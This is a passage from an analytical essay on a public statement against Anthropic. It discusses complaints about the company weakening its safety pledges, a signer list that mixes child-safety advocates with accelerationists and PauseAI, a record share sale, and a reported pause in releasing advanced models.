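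These complaints rely on knowledge and profit, the two parts of the child-harm charge that fit frontier companies best, but they allege a broken promise rather than an injury to a child. Anthropic has long answered critics by arguing that if somebody is going to build powerful AI, it is better to have safety-minded companies at the frontier. That is a reason for it to compete, but not for it to weaken its pledges.

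At least two of the roughly 90 people named on the statement's website come from the campaign to protect children. Sarah Gardner co-founded the Heat Initiative, and Meetali Jain founded Tech Justice Law, which helped bring Garcia's case. Their signatures are modest evidence that allies on child safety can also become allies on frontier AI risk. But the list includes both Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and the founder of PauseAI. These signers distrust the same company but disagree about the danger, so they are unlikely to support the same law.

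Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion the day after the statement, a record for a first sale of shares, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The timing doesn't show that the statement caused the pause. But unlike most measures won by the child-harm charge, the pause keeps new models from adults as well as children.
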